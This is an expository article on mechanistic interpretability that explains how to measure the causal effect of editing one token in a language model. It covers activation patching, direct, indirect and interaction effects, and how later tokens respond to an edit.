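# Measuring the Causal Effect of One Token in a Language Model When Later Tokens Respond

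## What does changing one token mean, and why do later tokens respond?

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To generate text, it picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. To measure what one token contributes, researchers change the token, or the numbers the model computes at its position, and observe the effect on the output. This practice is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal computations produce a model's behavior. Most of its vocabulary comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions.

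The effect of changing one token is hard to measure because later tokens respond to the change. A model computes its internal state for each token partly from the tokens before it, so a change at one position also alters the states at later positions. If the model is still generating text, it may also write different words. Two researchers can make the same change to the same token and report very different effects because one let the later tokens respond and the other held them fixed.

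Here, the edited token is the position where the researcher makes the change. The later tokens are all the positions after it, whether they came with the prompt or the model wrote them.

### A grid of positions and layers

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, tested models on a small customer-service decision, and a version of it makes a convenient example: *Cancel an order only if its status is pending. Status: pending.* If a researcher changes the second *pending* to *shipped*, the right action flips from canceling the order to denying the request. (Suppose that each of those two words is a single token.)

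It helps to picture the model's work on this prompt as a grid, the way Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, draw it. Give each token position a column and each layer a row. At the bottom of a column sits the embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token. Each layer, or block, then adds two contributions to the vector, one from attention and one from a small network called an MLP:

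$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after block $\ell$, $a$ is the attention output, and $m$ is the MLP output. Each block adds its outputs to the hidden state, so the state at each position is a running sum, called the residual stream. The model computes its next-token prediction from the hidden state at the last position after the final block.

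The MLP works on one column at a time, while attention moves information between columns. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an attention head as reading information from one token's residual stream and writing it to another's. At every position, the head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the state just below. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at positions $j \le i$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values at those positions. The restriction to $j \le i$ is called the causal mask, and it prevents information from flowing leftward.

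Because of the mask, keys and values at past positions do not depend on later tokens, so the software stores them in a key-value cache (KV cache) and reuses them for each new token. Each stored key or value is computed from the hidden state one layer down, and above the first block that state depends on the whole text up to that point. The cache entry for the word *is* therefore depends on the preceding text as well as the word itself. *PatchKV* (2026), a paper on repairing caches after documents change, concludes that a stored entry may no longer be valid even when the tokens match.

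### One edit, block by block

If we swap *pending* for *shipped* at position $e$, only the embedding at $e$ changes in the bottom row. In block 1, the model computes a new key and value at $e$. Every later position attends to $e$, so every later column leaves the block with a slightly different state. Attention weights can be tiny but not exactly zero, so in exact arithmetic all these states change, though whether they change enough to matter is an empirical question. In block 2, the later positions also have new keys and values, so the edit affects the last position both directly from $e$ and through each token in between. The same thing happens again in every further block.

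At each block, the edited token's influence either stays at its current position or moves to a later one, so it can travel $d$ positions through $N$ blocks in $\binom{N+d-1}{d}$ ways. In a 32-block model, that gives about 1.1 billion routes to a token ten positions later. Only 32 of these go directly from the edited token to the later one, one for each block where the jump could happen. The count doesn't measure how much influence each route carries, and most may carry almost none, but it suggests that holding the tokens in between fixed is a significant choice.

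Editing a token changes nothing at the positions before it. Li measured the change in keys and values before the altered field and got exactly 0.0.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) give a much-cited example of a token edit in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which mainly studies versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After *The nurse said that*, the model gave *he* a probability of about 3.1% and *she* about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With *man* in place of *nurse*, the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The words *said that* appear in both runs, but their hidden states differ. The ratio alone doesn't show how much of the increase came directly from *man* and how much came through *said* and *that*.

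### Edits that start partway up

A token edit changes the input at the bottom of the grid. An activation edit leaves the token as it was and changes the hidden state at position $e$ after a block $L$ of the researcher's choice. The researcher either overwrites that state or adds a vector to it. Adding a vector is called steering.

The choice of $L$ limits which layers the edit can affect. Block $k$ computes its keys and values from the states that block $k-1$ produced, so altering a state after block $L$ leaves the keys and values in blocks 1 to $L$ unchanged at every position. Later tokens' states also stay the same up to layer $L$ and can first change in block $L+1$. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) proves this as part of an argument about where in a model to insert a learned vector. In the 32-block example, an edit after block 16 leaves about 3.3 million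 of the 1.1 billion routes, an edit after block 31 leaves one, and an edit after block 32 leaves none.

Ding and colleagues show that an edit to the prompt's states at that top row can matter only at the prompt's final token, and only for the first token of the answer. Their result assumes that the answer's tokens stay fixed. If the model generates its own answer, a different first token becomes input to every later token, so the edit can change the whole reply even though it touched no stored key or value.

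If editing a token's activation at a late layer has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the token does not matter, because its information may already have reached later tokens at earlier layers. In Li's experiments, the answer that depended on the status field could be decoded from later tokens about a third of the way up the model. Overwriting the state at the status token halfway up would probably be too late to remove that information from the later tokens.

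### The network as a causal model

The standard way to describe such a system in causal inference is a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and, for each variable that the model determines, a function that sets its value from some of the others. The remaining variables get their values from outside the model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a transformer as a structural causal model. The prompt comes from outside, the variables inside are the hidden states, the attention and MLP outputs and the logits (the raw scores that the transformer converts to probabilities), and the functions are the network's layers. Researchers know a neural network's causal diagram exactly because the network's program specifies it, whereas in most sciences the diagram is a hypothesis.

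An intervention, written $do(Z = z')$, replaces the function that sets $Z$ with the constant $z'$ and leaves all other functions unchanged. $Z$ then no longer depends on its former causes, but it still influences everything downstream. A token edit is an intervention on the input, and an activation edit is an intervention on a cell of the grid.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) describes this as a procedure. The model computes the cells in causal order, each one after the cells it depends on. At each cell on the researcher's list, it replaces the computed vector with the supplied one. Cells above and to the right then respond automatically. The replacement fixes only the listed cell, and higher blocks in the same column keep adding to the vector. To prevent this, Hochman and colleagues had to copy one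 layer's state into every higher layer at the same position.

As Vig and colleagues point out, researchers can run the same prompt both with and without an edit, whereas in medicine they can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Comparing the two runs isolates the effect of the edit as long as the model is run deterministically. If the model samples its words at random, the random draws are another outside variable, and the runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the edit.

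### Clean runs, corrupted runs and patching

Changing one word changes many of the model's activations. Researchers use activation patching to find out which of those changes matter. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts, *The Colosseum is in* and *The Louvre is in*. The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one activation with the saved one from the same place. If the score for *Paris* goes up and the score for *Rome* goes down, that activation carried information about which landmark was in the prompt. The researcher repeats this for each activation they want to test.

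By convention, the clean run shows the behavior under study and the corrupted run is the altered one. Activations can be copied in either direction. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the original was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the output requires two components together, restoring only one has no effect, but breaking either one ruins the result. If either component is enough alone, restoring one brings the behavior back, but breaking only one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating the two directions as mirror images, and a null result in only one direction calls for the same caution.

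Meng and colleagues used the denoising direction to look for facts in GPT-2 XL. They corrupted prompts such as *The Space Needle is in downtown* by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, then restored one hidden state at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single state at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. The rest of the computation ran without further intervention, so the 8.7 points include any effect the restored state had through later tokens in the layers above.

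### Three ways to treat the later tokens

In the order example, suppose the model wrote *It is still in the warehouse, so I will* after *Status: pending.*, and its likely next word is *cancel*. If the researcher now changes *pending* to *shipped*, what should happen to the sentence about the warehouse?

| Treatment | Words after the edit | Hidden states after the edit | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
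| Frozen states | Same as before | Same as before, except at the last position | The states over *It is still in the warehouse, so I* come from the *pending* run; only *will* reads the new status |
| Recomputed states | Same as before | New | The model processes *Status: shipped. It is still in the warehouse, so I will* from the edit onward |
| Regenerated text | New | New | The model writes on from *Status: shipped.* and may produce *It has already left, so I must* |

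When the states of later tokens are frozen, the last position must stay unfrozen, because the prediction is computed there and otherwise could not change. The experiment then measures only the edited token's direct effect on that position.

Recomputing the states carries the change into every later column, but the later words stay the same. The model wrote them because the status was *pending*, so they now contradict the edit and push the model toward its old answer. A researcher should keep them to measure what *shipped* does in this exact text, but regenerate them to learn what the model would have done with a shipped order. With regenerated text, the two runs may soon be about different things, and sampling adds noise.

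Ordinary patching at one position in the middle of a prompt causes the model to recompute the states at later positions, at least in the layers above the patch. This is easy to overlook because the researcher edits only one position. In *Copying Before Suppression*, for example, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used prompts of the form *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*, where the right continuation is *Mary*. They overwrote the state at the second *John* in a band of layers, kept the words unchanged, and let the rest of the forward pass run normally. In a fully trained model with 160 million parameters, the right name's average logit lead over the repeated name fell from +3.79 to −0.33. The model makes its prediction at the final *to*, four tokens after the patch, so the entire change of 4.1 had to move between positions through attention. Some of it may have gone directly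 from *John* to the final *to*, and some through *gave a drink*. The experiment does not separate these routes and was not meant to. Path patching does this by restricting a patch to chosen connections.

A patch cannot change later words that the prompt supplies, but it can change words the model writes afterward. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, a 2026 study of patched reasoning, overwrites the state at the last token of the prompt. The higher layers process the altered state, and then the model begins its answer. Each new word can draw on the altered cache entries at that position and on any earlier words of the answer that the patch changed.

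The way a program handles the KV cache can also determine whether later states respond to an edit, even if nobody chose that behavior. If the program swaps a token, recomputes the cache only at that position and reuses the rest, the later states stay frozen. Li did this on purpose and found that models acted on the old value of the field. Cached states can also differ when the text is identical. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, compared models' choices under a cache left over from a steered run with their choices under a cache rebuilt from the same text without steering. The leftover cache robustly shifted the choice in five of seven models.

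Partial recomputation is closer to freezing than one might expect. In *Contiguity, Not Importance*, Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026) edited one fact in contexts of about 5,000 tokens, then updated eight later positions chosen for their causal importance. Copying in those positions' states from a fully correct run recovered 0.92 to 0.97 of the shift toward the new answer, but recomputing them in place recovered only 0.01 to 0.21. A copied state contains information from the correct run, while a recomputed state takes in outdated information again from neighbors that were not updated. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about patching in general, noting that a clean activation from a high layer was computed from clean versions of everything below it. "Recomputed states" therefore has to mean the states at all positions from the edit onward.

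### Total, direct and indirect effects

The three treatments differ in what they allow to vary, and causal inference has names for the resulting quantities. Here $x$ is the original token, $x'$ is its replacement, and $M$ is a specified set of intermediate states, such as the hidden states of all later tokens except the last. These states take the values $M(x)$ without the edit and $M(x')$ with it. The outcome $Y$ could be, for instance, the logit of *deny* minus the logit of *cancel*.

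The total effect is the change in the outcome when everything after the edit may respond:

$$TE = Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x, M(x))$$

The direct effect is the change when the researcher makes the edit but holds $M$ at its unedited values:

$$DE = Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x))$$

For the indirect effect, the researcher leaves the token alone and gives $M$ the values it would have had under the edit:

$$IE = Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x, M(x))$$

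These follow the "natural" effects defined in Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). Pearl distinguishes them from the controlled direct effect, in which the experimenter fixes $M$ at a chosen value $m$. He illustrates the difference with a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only when aspirin is present. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin stays at its untreated level, which is none, but it does have one if the experimenter fixes aspirin at one tablet. A researcher who sets the later tokens' states to zero or to an average, instead of their unedited values, is measuring a controlled effect, which may differ from the natural one.

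Li measured all three as fractions of the total effect. When Li refreshed the field but froze the later states, Llama-3.1-8B recovered −0.028 of the flip from *cancel* to *deny*, so the direct effect was about zero. When Li also recomputed everything after the field, the model recovered 1.0, which is the total effect. When Li left the field unchanged and substituted later states that belonged to the opposite conclusion, the decision followed those states almost completely, so the indirect effect was also about 1.0.

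That split depends on the task as much as on the token. Mao and colleagues paired each edit with two kinds of question. When the question asked for the edited text itself, refreshing the edited span plus 32 random later positions recovered nearly all of the shift (0.98 or more). When the edit changed an alias and the model had to look up that alias's value in an unchanged table later in the text, the same refresh recovered less than a tenth.

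In a nonlinear system, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, and the difference is an interaction. Li's figures add up well, and Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that theirs roughly did too.

The named set $M$ also needs to be stated every time. McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect with every other variable in the network held fixed. Only activations at the last position can then have a direct effect on the next-token prediction, because activations at earlier positions can affect it only through attention outputs, which are held fixed. An earlier token therefore has zero direct effect under this definition, however much it affects the prediction overall. The same token may have a large direct effect if the last position is allowed to change.

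Whether an effect is called indirect or total depends on which change counts as the cause. Meng and colleagues recovered 8.7 points by restoring one hidden state. They call this an indirect effect because they treat the noise on the subject's embeddings as the cause, and the hidden state lies between that noise and the output. McGrath and colleagues would call the result of the same operation a total effect because they treat the change to the hidden state as the cause, and everything downstream of it was free to respond.

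## What goes wrong when each token is tested on its own?

To find out which tokens matter, a researcher can edit one token, score it by how much the output changes, and restore it before testing the next. The researcher then ranks the scores, adds them up, or discards the tokens that scored near zero. This method treats tokens as separate units, much like patients in a drug trial. Statisticians have studied trials in which the units affect one another, and much of what they have learned applies here.

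### The no-interference assumption

Analysts of a drug trial usually assume no interference, which Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, describe as the assumption that a subject's outcome depends only on that subject's own treatment. Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025), in *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*, write it as an equation:

$$Y_i(x_i; \mathbf{x}_{-i}) = Y_i(x_i; \mathbf{x}'_{-i})$$

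Here $Y_i$ is the outcome of unit $i$, $x_i$ is its own treatment, and $\mathbf{x}_{-i}$ and $\mathbf{x}'_{-i}$ are any two ways of treating all the other units. A pill for high blood pressure probably satisfies the equation, but a vaccine doesn't, because vaccinating one person also protects that person's neighbors.

Without the assumption, each unit has many more potential outcomes. A unit that is either treated or untreated has two if only its own treatment affects it, but $2^{20}$, about a million, if the treatment of every unit in a group of 20 can affect it. Ordinary comparisons also become hard to interpret. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) cites Michael Sobel's 2006 result that, under interference, the average difference between treated and untreated units mixes direct effects with spillovers, even if the experimenter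 assigned treatment at random.

In a prompt, each position is a unit, the word there is its treatment, and the hidden state there is its outcome. The assumption fails by design because attention computes each state partly from the states to its left. If it held, the state at the last position would depend only on the last word, and the model would make much the same prediction after every prompt that ended in *to*. Researchers don't believe this about the last position, but in a single-token test they can easily treat the tokens between the edit and the last position as if the edit didn't affect them.

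Bhadra and Schweinberger distinguish two ways a treatment can reach other units, using the example of teenagers who see advertisements for designer clothes. In spillover, a teenager shares the advertisement with a friend. In contagion, the teenager buys the clothes, and the friend sees them and wants some too. Tokens influence each other almost entirely by contagion, because above the first block each token attends to neighbors whose states have already changed in response to other tokens.

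A weaker assumption does hold, which is that units may affect each other within a block but not across blocks. Ogburn and VanderWeele call this partial interference. Each prompt is a block, since two prompts that the model processes separately can't affect each other. Comparing complete runs is therefore safe, and a study of 1,000 prompts with 15 tokens each has 1,000 independent observations, not 15,000.

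### A linear case, where the scores add up to too much

Take a sequence of two tokens and one output, and let each token's state be a single number. Token 1 is the edited token. It passes 0.2 of its state straight to the output and 0.8 of it to token 2, and token 2 passes its whole state to the output:

$$t_2 = 0.8\,t_1, \qquad Y = 0.2\,t_1 + t_2$$

In the clean run $t_1 = 1$, so $t_2 = 0.8$ and the output is 1.0. In the corrupted run $t_1 = 0$ and everything else is 0 too. This is a small example of a contagion model that Bhadra and Schweinberger discuss, in which each unit's outcome is the effect of its own treatment plus a weighted sum of other units' outcomes. To solve such a model, one multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products. Here the direct path to the output contributes 0.2 and the path through token 2 contributes $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$.

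If the researcher switches off token 1 but freezes token 2 at 0.8, the output falls by 0.2. If token 2 is free to respond, the output falls by 1.0, which is the total effect. Li's customer-service experiment was an extreme case of this. The weight on the direct path was about zero, so the frozen test did not show that the status field decided the answer.

The researcher then tests token 2 by giving it its state from the corrupted run, and the output falls by 0.8. Adding that to token 1's total effect gives 1.8, although the output could fall by only 1.0. Both scores include the path through token 2, so the sum counts its 0.8 twice.

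Adding the two scores gives the wrong total, even though each score is correct. In *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, Carter, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in epidemiology, where researchers use genetic variants as natural experiments. They simulated an exposure that acted through three intermediate variables, one of which caused another. When they estimated the effect through each variable separately and added the estimates, they overstated the combined share of the effect by 6%, which matched the share that ran through both of the linked variables. The estimate for the variable that caused the other was unbiased.

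Real data can produce the same symptom. *Immune markers mediate genetic relationships between immune diseases and psychiatric disorders*, a genetics study, found that the shares of the link between a group of immune diseases and two kinds of psychiatric outcome attributed to several immune markers added up to more than 100%. In a joint model of the markers, the combined share was 100% for one outcome and about 94% for the other. The markers were correlated, but this kind of model doesn't establish which markers cause which, so the overlap may not come from a causal chain like the one from token 1 to token 2.

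In the linear case, freezing corrects the sum. The frozen score for token 1 is 0.2 and the score for token 2 is 0.8, which add up to 1.0. But the ranking is then misleading for many purposes, because token 1 gets a quarter of token 2's score even though token 2 would have had nothing to pass on without token 1.

### A redundant case, where the scores add up to too little

Suppose instead that token 2 copies token 1 and the output is the larger of the two:

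$$t_2 = t_1, \qquad Y = \max(t_1, t_2)$$

The states of tokens 1 and 2 are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If the researcher switches off token 1 and freezes token 2, the copy in token 2 keeps the output at 1. The output also stays at 1 if the researcher switches off only token 2, because token 1 still holds the original. The output falls to 0 only when the researcher switches off token 1 and lets token 2 respond.

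| What the researcher switches off | Fall in output, linear case | Fall in output, redundant case |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1, with token 2 frozen | 0.2 | 0 |
| Token 1, with token 2 free to respond | 1.0 | 1 |
| Token 2 only | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both tokens | 1.0 | 1 |

A researcher who froze token 2 would score both tokens at 0 and might conclude that neither mattered, but dropping both would lose the whole output. No single rule for adding scores works in both networks. The correct total is 1 in each. Frozen scores add up to 1 in the linear network (0.2 + 0.8) but to 0 in the redundant one (0 + 0). Scores that include the response of later tokens add up to 1 in the redundant network (1 + 0) but to 1.8 in the linear one (1.0 + 0.8).

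Ordinary text often contains this kind of redundancy. If a prompt reads *Status: pending. It is pending, so I will*, the second *pending* repeats the first. Changing the first and recomputing the later states doesn't remove the second, because it is still in the prompt. The same problem arises when a researcher deletes one step of a model's written reasoning and keeps the others, some of which may restate it.

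### Splitting the total effect into three parts

The two cases differ in one number, the interaction. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out what that number does to activation patching. They pick one component of a model as the mediator $M$ and call everything that carries information around it the bypass. Let $a$ be the clean input and $a'$ the corrupted one. $Y(a)$ and $Y(a')$ are the outputs of the two ordinary runs, and $Y(a', M(a))$ is the output of a corrupted run in which the researcher gives $M$ its clean activation. The total effect is $Y(a) - Y(a')$, and it has three parts:

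$$PIE = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

$$PDE = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$$

$$INT = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

$$TE = PIE + PDE + INT$$

PIE, the pure indirect effect, is the gain from restoring only the mediator. PDE, the pure direct effect, is the gain from restoring only the bypass. These are the indirect and direct effects defined earlier, with the corrupted run as the starting point. INT is the remainder, the extra gain or loss from restoring both together.

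In the redundant case, let token 2 be the mediator. Restoring token 2 alone brings the output from 0 to 1, so PIE is 1. Restoring token 1 with token 2 held at 0 also brings it to 1, so PDE is 1. Restoring both gives 1 as well, so the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. The three parts sum to the total effect, $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. In the linear case, the parts are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

This explains why noising and denoising can disagree about the same component. Denoising the mediator gives exactly PIE, while noising it gives

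$$Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) = PIE + INT$$

For token 2 in the redundant case, denoising gives 1 and noising gives 0. Denoising measures token 2's contribution while token 1 is off, and noising measures it while token 1 is on. The difference between the two results equals the interaction between the tokens. Meng and colleagues restored one hidden state, so they measured a pure indirect effect. Corrupting that state in a clean run could have given a different figure.

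The opposite kind of interaction occurs when the output requires both parts. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) uses clownfish as an example. Clownfish are all born male, and one adult male in each group becomes female. The group of males is the cause, the female is the mediator and the offspring are the outcome. Neither males alone nor a female alone produce offspring, so PIE and PDE are both 0 and the whole effect is interaction.

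(The names are a trap. Pearl's natural indirect effect is the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the *pure* indirect effect. They follow VanderWeele and keep "natural indirect effect" for the noising quantity, interaction included. Two papers can report a natural indirect effect for the same component and mean different things.)

*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) shows that the share of an effect attributed to the later token depends on a choice. With one mediator, there are two valid ways to split a total effect into a direct and an indirect part, and they differ only in which part includes the interaction. In the redundant case, the total effect is 1, and one split assigns all of it to the direct path while the other assigns all of it to the path through token 2. Daniel and colleagues call the choice somewhat arbitrary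 in many contexts.

With two mediators, where the earlier one can affect the later one, there are four paths and 24 valid ways to split the total effect among them. Each further mediator doubles the number of paths, so ten later tokens with one state each would give 1,024. If a researcher measures every path from the same starting run, which is the natural approach, the results may not add up to the total effect.

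### When the interaction is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the size of the interaction:

$$|INT| \le \|\delta_M\| \; \|\delta_B\| \; \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

The first factor is the distance by which the change of input moves the mediator's output, and the second is the distance by which it moves the bypass. In the third, $\Psi$ is the function that the rest of the network computes from that point to the measured outcome, and $\nabla^2 \Psi$ is its matrix of second derivatives, a measure of how sharply it bends. The maximum is over the region between the four runs. If the edit leaves the mediator or the bypass unmoved, the interaction is zero. It is also zero if the rest of the network is affine (linear plus a constant) over that region, however far the edit moves the two. The redundant case has a large interaction because taking a maximum is anything but affine.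 (Strictly, the maximum has a kink and no second derivative there, so the limit covers only smoothed versions of it.)

The interaction also depends on which outcome the researcher chooses, because the outcome is part of $\Psi$. Suppose a model must choose between a right word and a wrong word, and the logit difference between them starts at 0. Two tokens each add 2 to the difference in favor of the right word, and together they add 4, so there is no interaction on the logit scale. On the probability scale, either token alone raises the probability of the right word from 0.50 to 0.88, a gain of 0.38, and both together raise it to 0.98, a gain of 0.48. The separate gains add up to 0.76, so the interaction is $0.48 - 0.76 = -0.28$.

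The limit may also explain why Vig and colleagues found direct and indirect effects that roughly added up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that this test swapped a single pronoun, *she* for *he*, which presumably changed the activations very little. In GPT-2 small, they also moved the activation of each of six attention heads gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

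Interaction is mostly absent from Tracr models, which are transformers compiled from short programs rather than trained. Researchers know exactly how these models work, so they use them to check whether interpretability methods find the right components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs, and in 99 of them every interaction was below 0.00001. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects usually add. A method that scores tokens or components one at a time could therefore do well on compiled models and fail on trained ones.

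### How much it matters in trained models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether interaction changes conclusions in practice. They computed the noising and denoising scores for every attention head in three sizes of GPT-2 and in models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They then compared the two rankings of heads using rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

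In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for a grammar task in which the corrupted prompt changed one word from singular to plural or back. For the *Mary and John* task, called indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used entirely new names. It was 0.603 for a gender-bias task from Vig and colleagues. It was 0.513 for the greater-than task, which uses sentences such as *The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17*, where any ending above 32 is a sensible continuation. The correlation was even lower in larger models on the two tasks with the lowest figures, at 0.15 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL.

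Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the clean and corrupted prompts are. That fits most of the results, but similarity must depend on more than the number of words changed. The corrupted greater-than prompt replaces only the last two digits of the first year with *01*, and GPT-2 handles such a pair of digits as one token. This one-token edit was enough to make the two rankings nearly unrelated in GPT-2 XL.

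A low correlation hides details that are visible in the scores of individual heads. These four heads are from GPT-2 small, tested on indirect object identification with new names in the corrupted prompts. Scores are in units of logit difference, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs, and ranks are out of 144 heads.

| Head | Denoising score | Interaction | Noising score | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
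|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| Layer 4, head 11 | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |

The two heads in layer 9 help copy the right name to the output. Restoring either one in a corrupted run (denoising) helps a great deal, but each contributes much less in a clean run, as measured by corrupting it (noising), partly because other heads can compensate. The sign of the effect changes for head 6, which is the second most helpful head in the model when measured by denoising and the third most harmful when measured by noising.

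The heads in layers 4 and 5 have the opposite problem. They help detect that a name has occurred twice, but the corrupted prompts contain no repeated name. Restoring one of these heads in a corrupted run does almost nothing because the other heads it works with lack the input they need. The averages also hide a lot of variation. For 22 of the 26 heads that earlier research identified as the circuit for this task, the denoising score varied from prompt to prompt by more than its average.

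### Editing several things at once

Researchers usually use single scores to choose a set of components, then patch the whole set. A theorem in the same paper states that the effect of corrupting a set is the sum of the separate noising effects plus a cross-interaction for every pair and larger group in the set. For a pair, the cross-interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects. Ten components have 45 pairs and 1,013 cross-interactions in all, none of which can be calculated from the single scores.

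The toy cases have cross-interactions of opposite sign. In the linear case, with token 2 free to respond, the joint effect is 1.0 and the separate effects are 1.0 and 0.8, so the cross-interaction is $-0.8$. That is the double-counted path. It is there even though the network is perfectly linear and INT is zero, so the curvature limit offers no protection against double counting. In the redundant case, with token 2 frozen, the joint effect is 1 and the separate effects are both 0, which gives $+1$. (If token 2 may respond, the cross-interaction there is 0, because chain and overlap cancel. A zero doesn't prove that two tokens are unrelated.)

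Interactions of both signs occur in GPT-2 small. In the *Mary and John* task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 36 pairs of heads in which one supplies information that the other uses, and all 36 had negative cross-interactions, from $-0.004$ to $-0.503$. In the greater-than task, they removed two MLPs, which they label MLP1 and MLP2. Removing MLP1 alone lowered the score by 0.374 and removing MLP2 alone lowered it by 0.517, but removing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. Each MLP partly compensated for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time understated their combined effect.

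Corrupting a larger set of heads can have a smaller effect. Corrupting the 26 heads of the *Mary and John* circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact (corrupting them alone lowers it by 1.44), but they push the model toward the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted.

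### Should researchers try to remove the interaction?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against subtracting the interaction term from noising scores and ranking components by PIE. In the *Mary and John* task, nine heads help detect the repeated name. Noising places all nine among the top 26, but ranking by PIE keeps only one of them there. The interaction was nearly all of what those heads contributed, rather than contamination in their scores. A method guaranteed to account for every interaction would have to test combinations of components, which is not feasible in a large model.

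They propose to report the interaction as a finding in its own right, as Ikram and VanderWeele recommend in medicine. In medicine, interaction can separate reversible damage, which leads to disease only while the risk factor persists, from irreversible damage, which leads to disease regardless. Vaccine researchers take a similar view of interference, which *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes as the source of the indirect effects they want to measure. In a language model, a large interaction indicates that a component's score depends on the state of everything else and may not carry over to another prompt. Once the clean and corrupted runs exist, computing the interaction takes only one noising run and one denoising run per component.

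This seems sound as a warning but is weaker as a guide to mechanism, because INT summarizes a component's interaction with the whole rest of the model in one number and doesn't identify which other components are involved. Four of the heads that researchers had labeled as backups had negative interactions, as one would expect if they duplicated the main name-copying heads. Yet corrupting the main heads barely changed the effect of three of those four backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also note that this circuit has unusually distinct parts, which other researchers had already mapped by testing combinations, and that one can't assume the same of other models and tasks.

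### From attention heads to token positions

In all of these experiments, the researchers patched attention heads or MLPs, and in the knockouts they patched each head at every position at once. They never patched a single token position, so applying the results to tokens is an inference. The three-part split still holds for tokens, because it is an identity among four outputs and $M$ can be the hidden state of one later token or of all of them. The curvature limit should also hold if we treat the states of all positions at one layer as a single long vector and the unpatched positions as the bypass. But the measured sizes don't carry over. For example, we can't use the rank correlation of 0.10 between two ways of scoring heads to predict how far two ways of scoring tokens would disagree.

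Li's experiment allows a rough token-level check. The direct and indirect effects added up to almost exactly the total effect, so the interaction was close to zero. The later tokens had replaced the field as the source of the answer, rather than merely duplicating it as token 2 does in the redundant case.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) compares narrow and wide edits more directly, in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. The researchers hypothesized that the state at each position encodes the token there and all the tokens before it, so they edited the states of many positions when they changed which token the model represented or where it belonged in the structure. They then repeated the edits at the target positions only. The results suggested that a token's identity is stored mostly at its own position, while information about structure is spread over many.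 A single-position test may therefore be enough to identify which word a model represents but still miss much of how the model represents that word's place in the sequence.

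## How can the effect that runs through later tokens be isolated?

When a researcher changes the state at one position and lets the model run on, the result combines the effects of every route from that position to the output. To separate these effects, the researcher has to let the change travel along some connections and block it on others.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is one of the best-known early methods for following information across token positions. Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022 with the Space Needle experiment. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, then restored one clean hidden state at a time.

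Repeating the restoration for every cell of the grid gives a map of where a clean state helps. Two regions stood out in GPT-2 XL. One was the top layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject, a few tokens earlier. A clean state there can help only if attention in later layers carries its information to later tokens.

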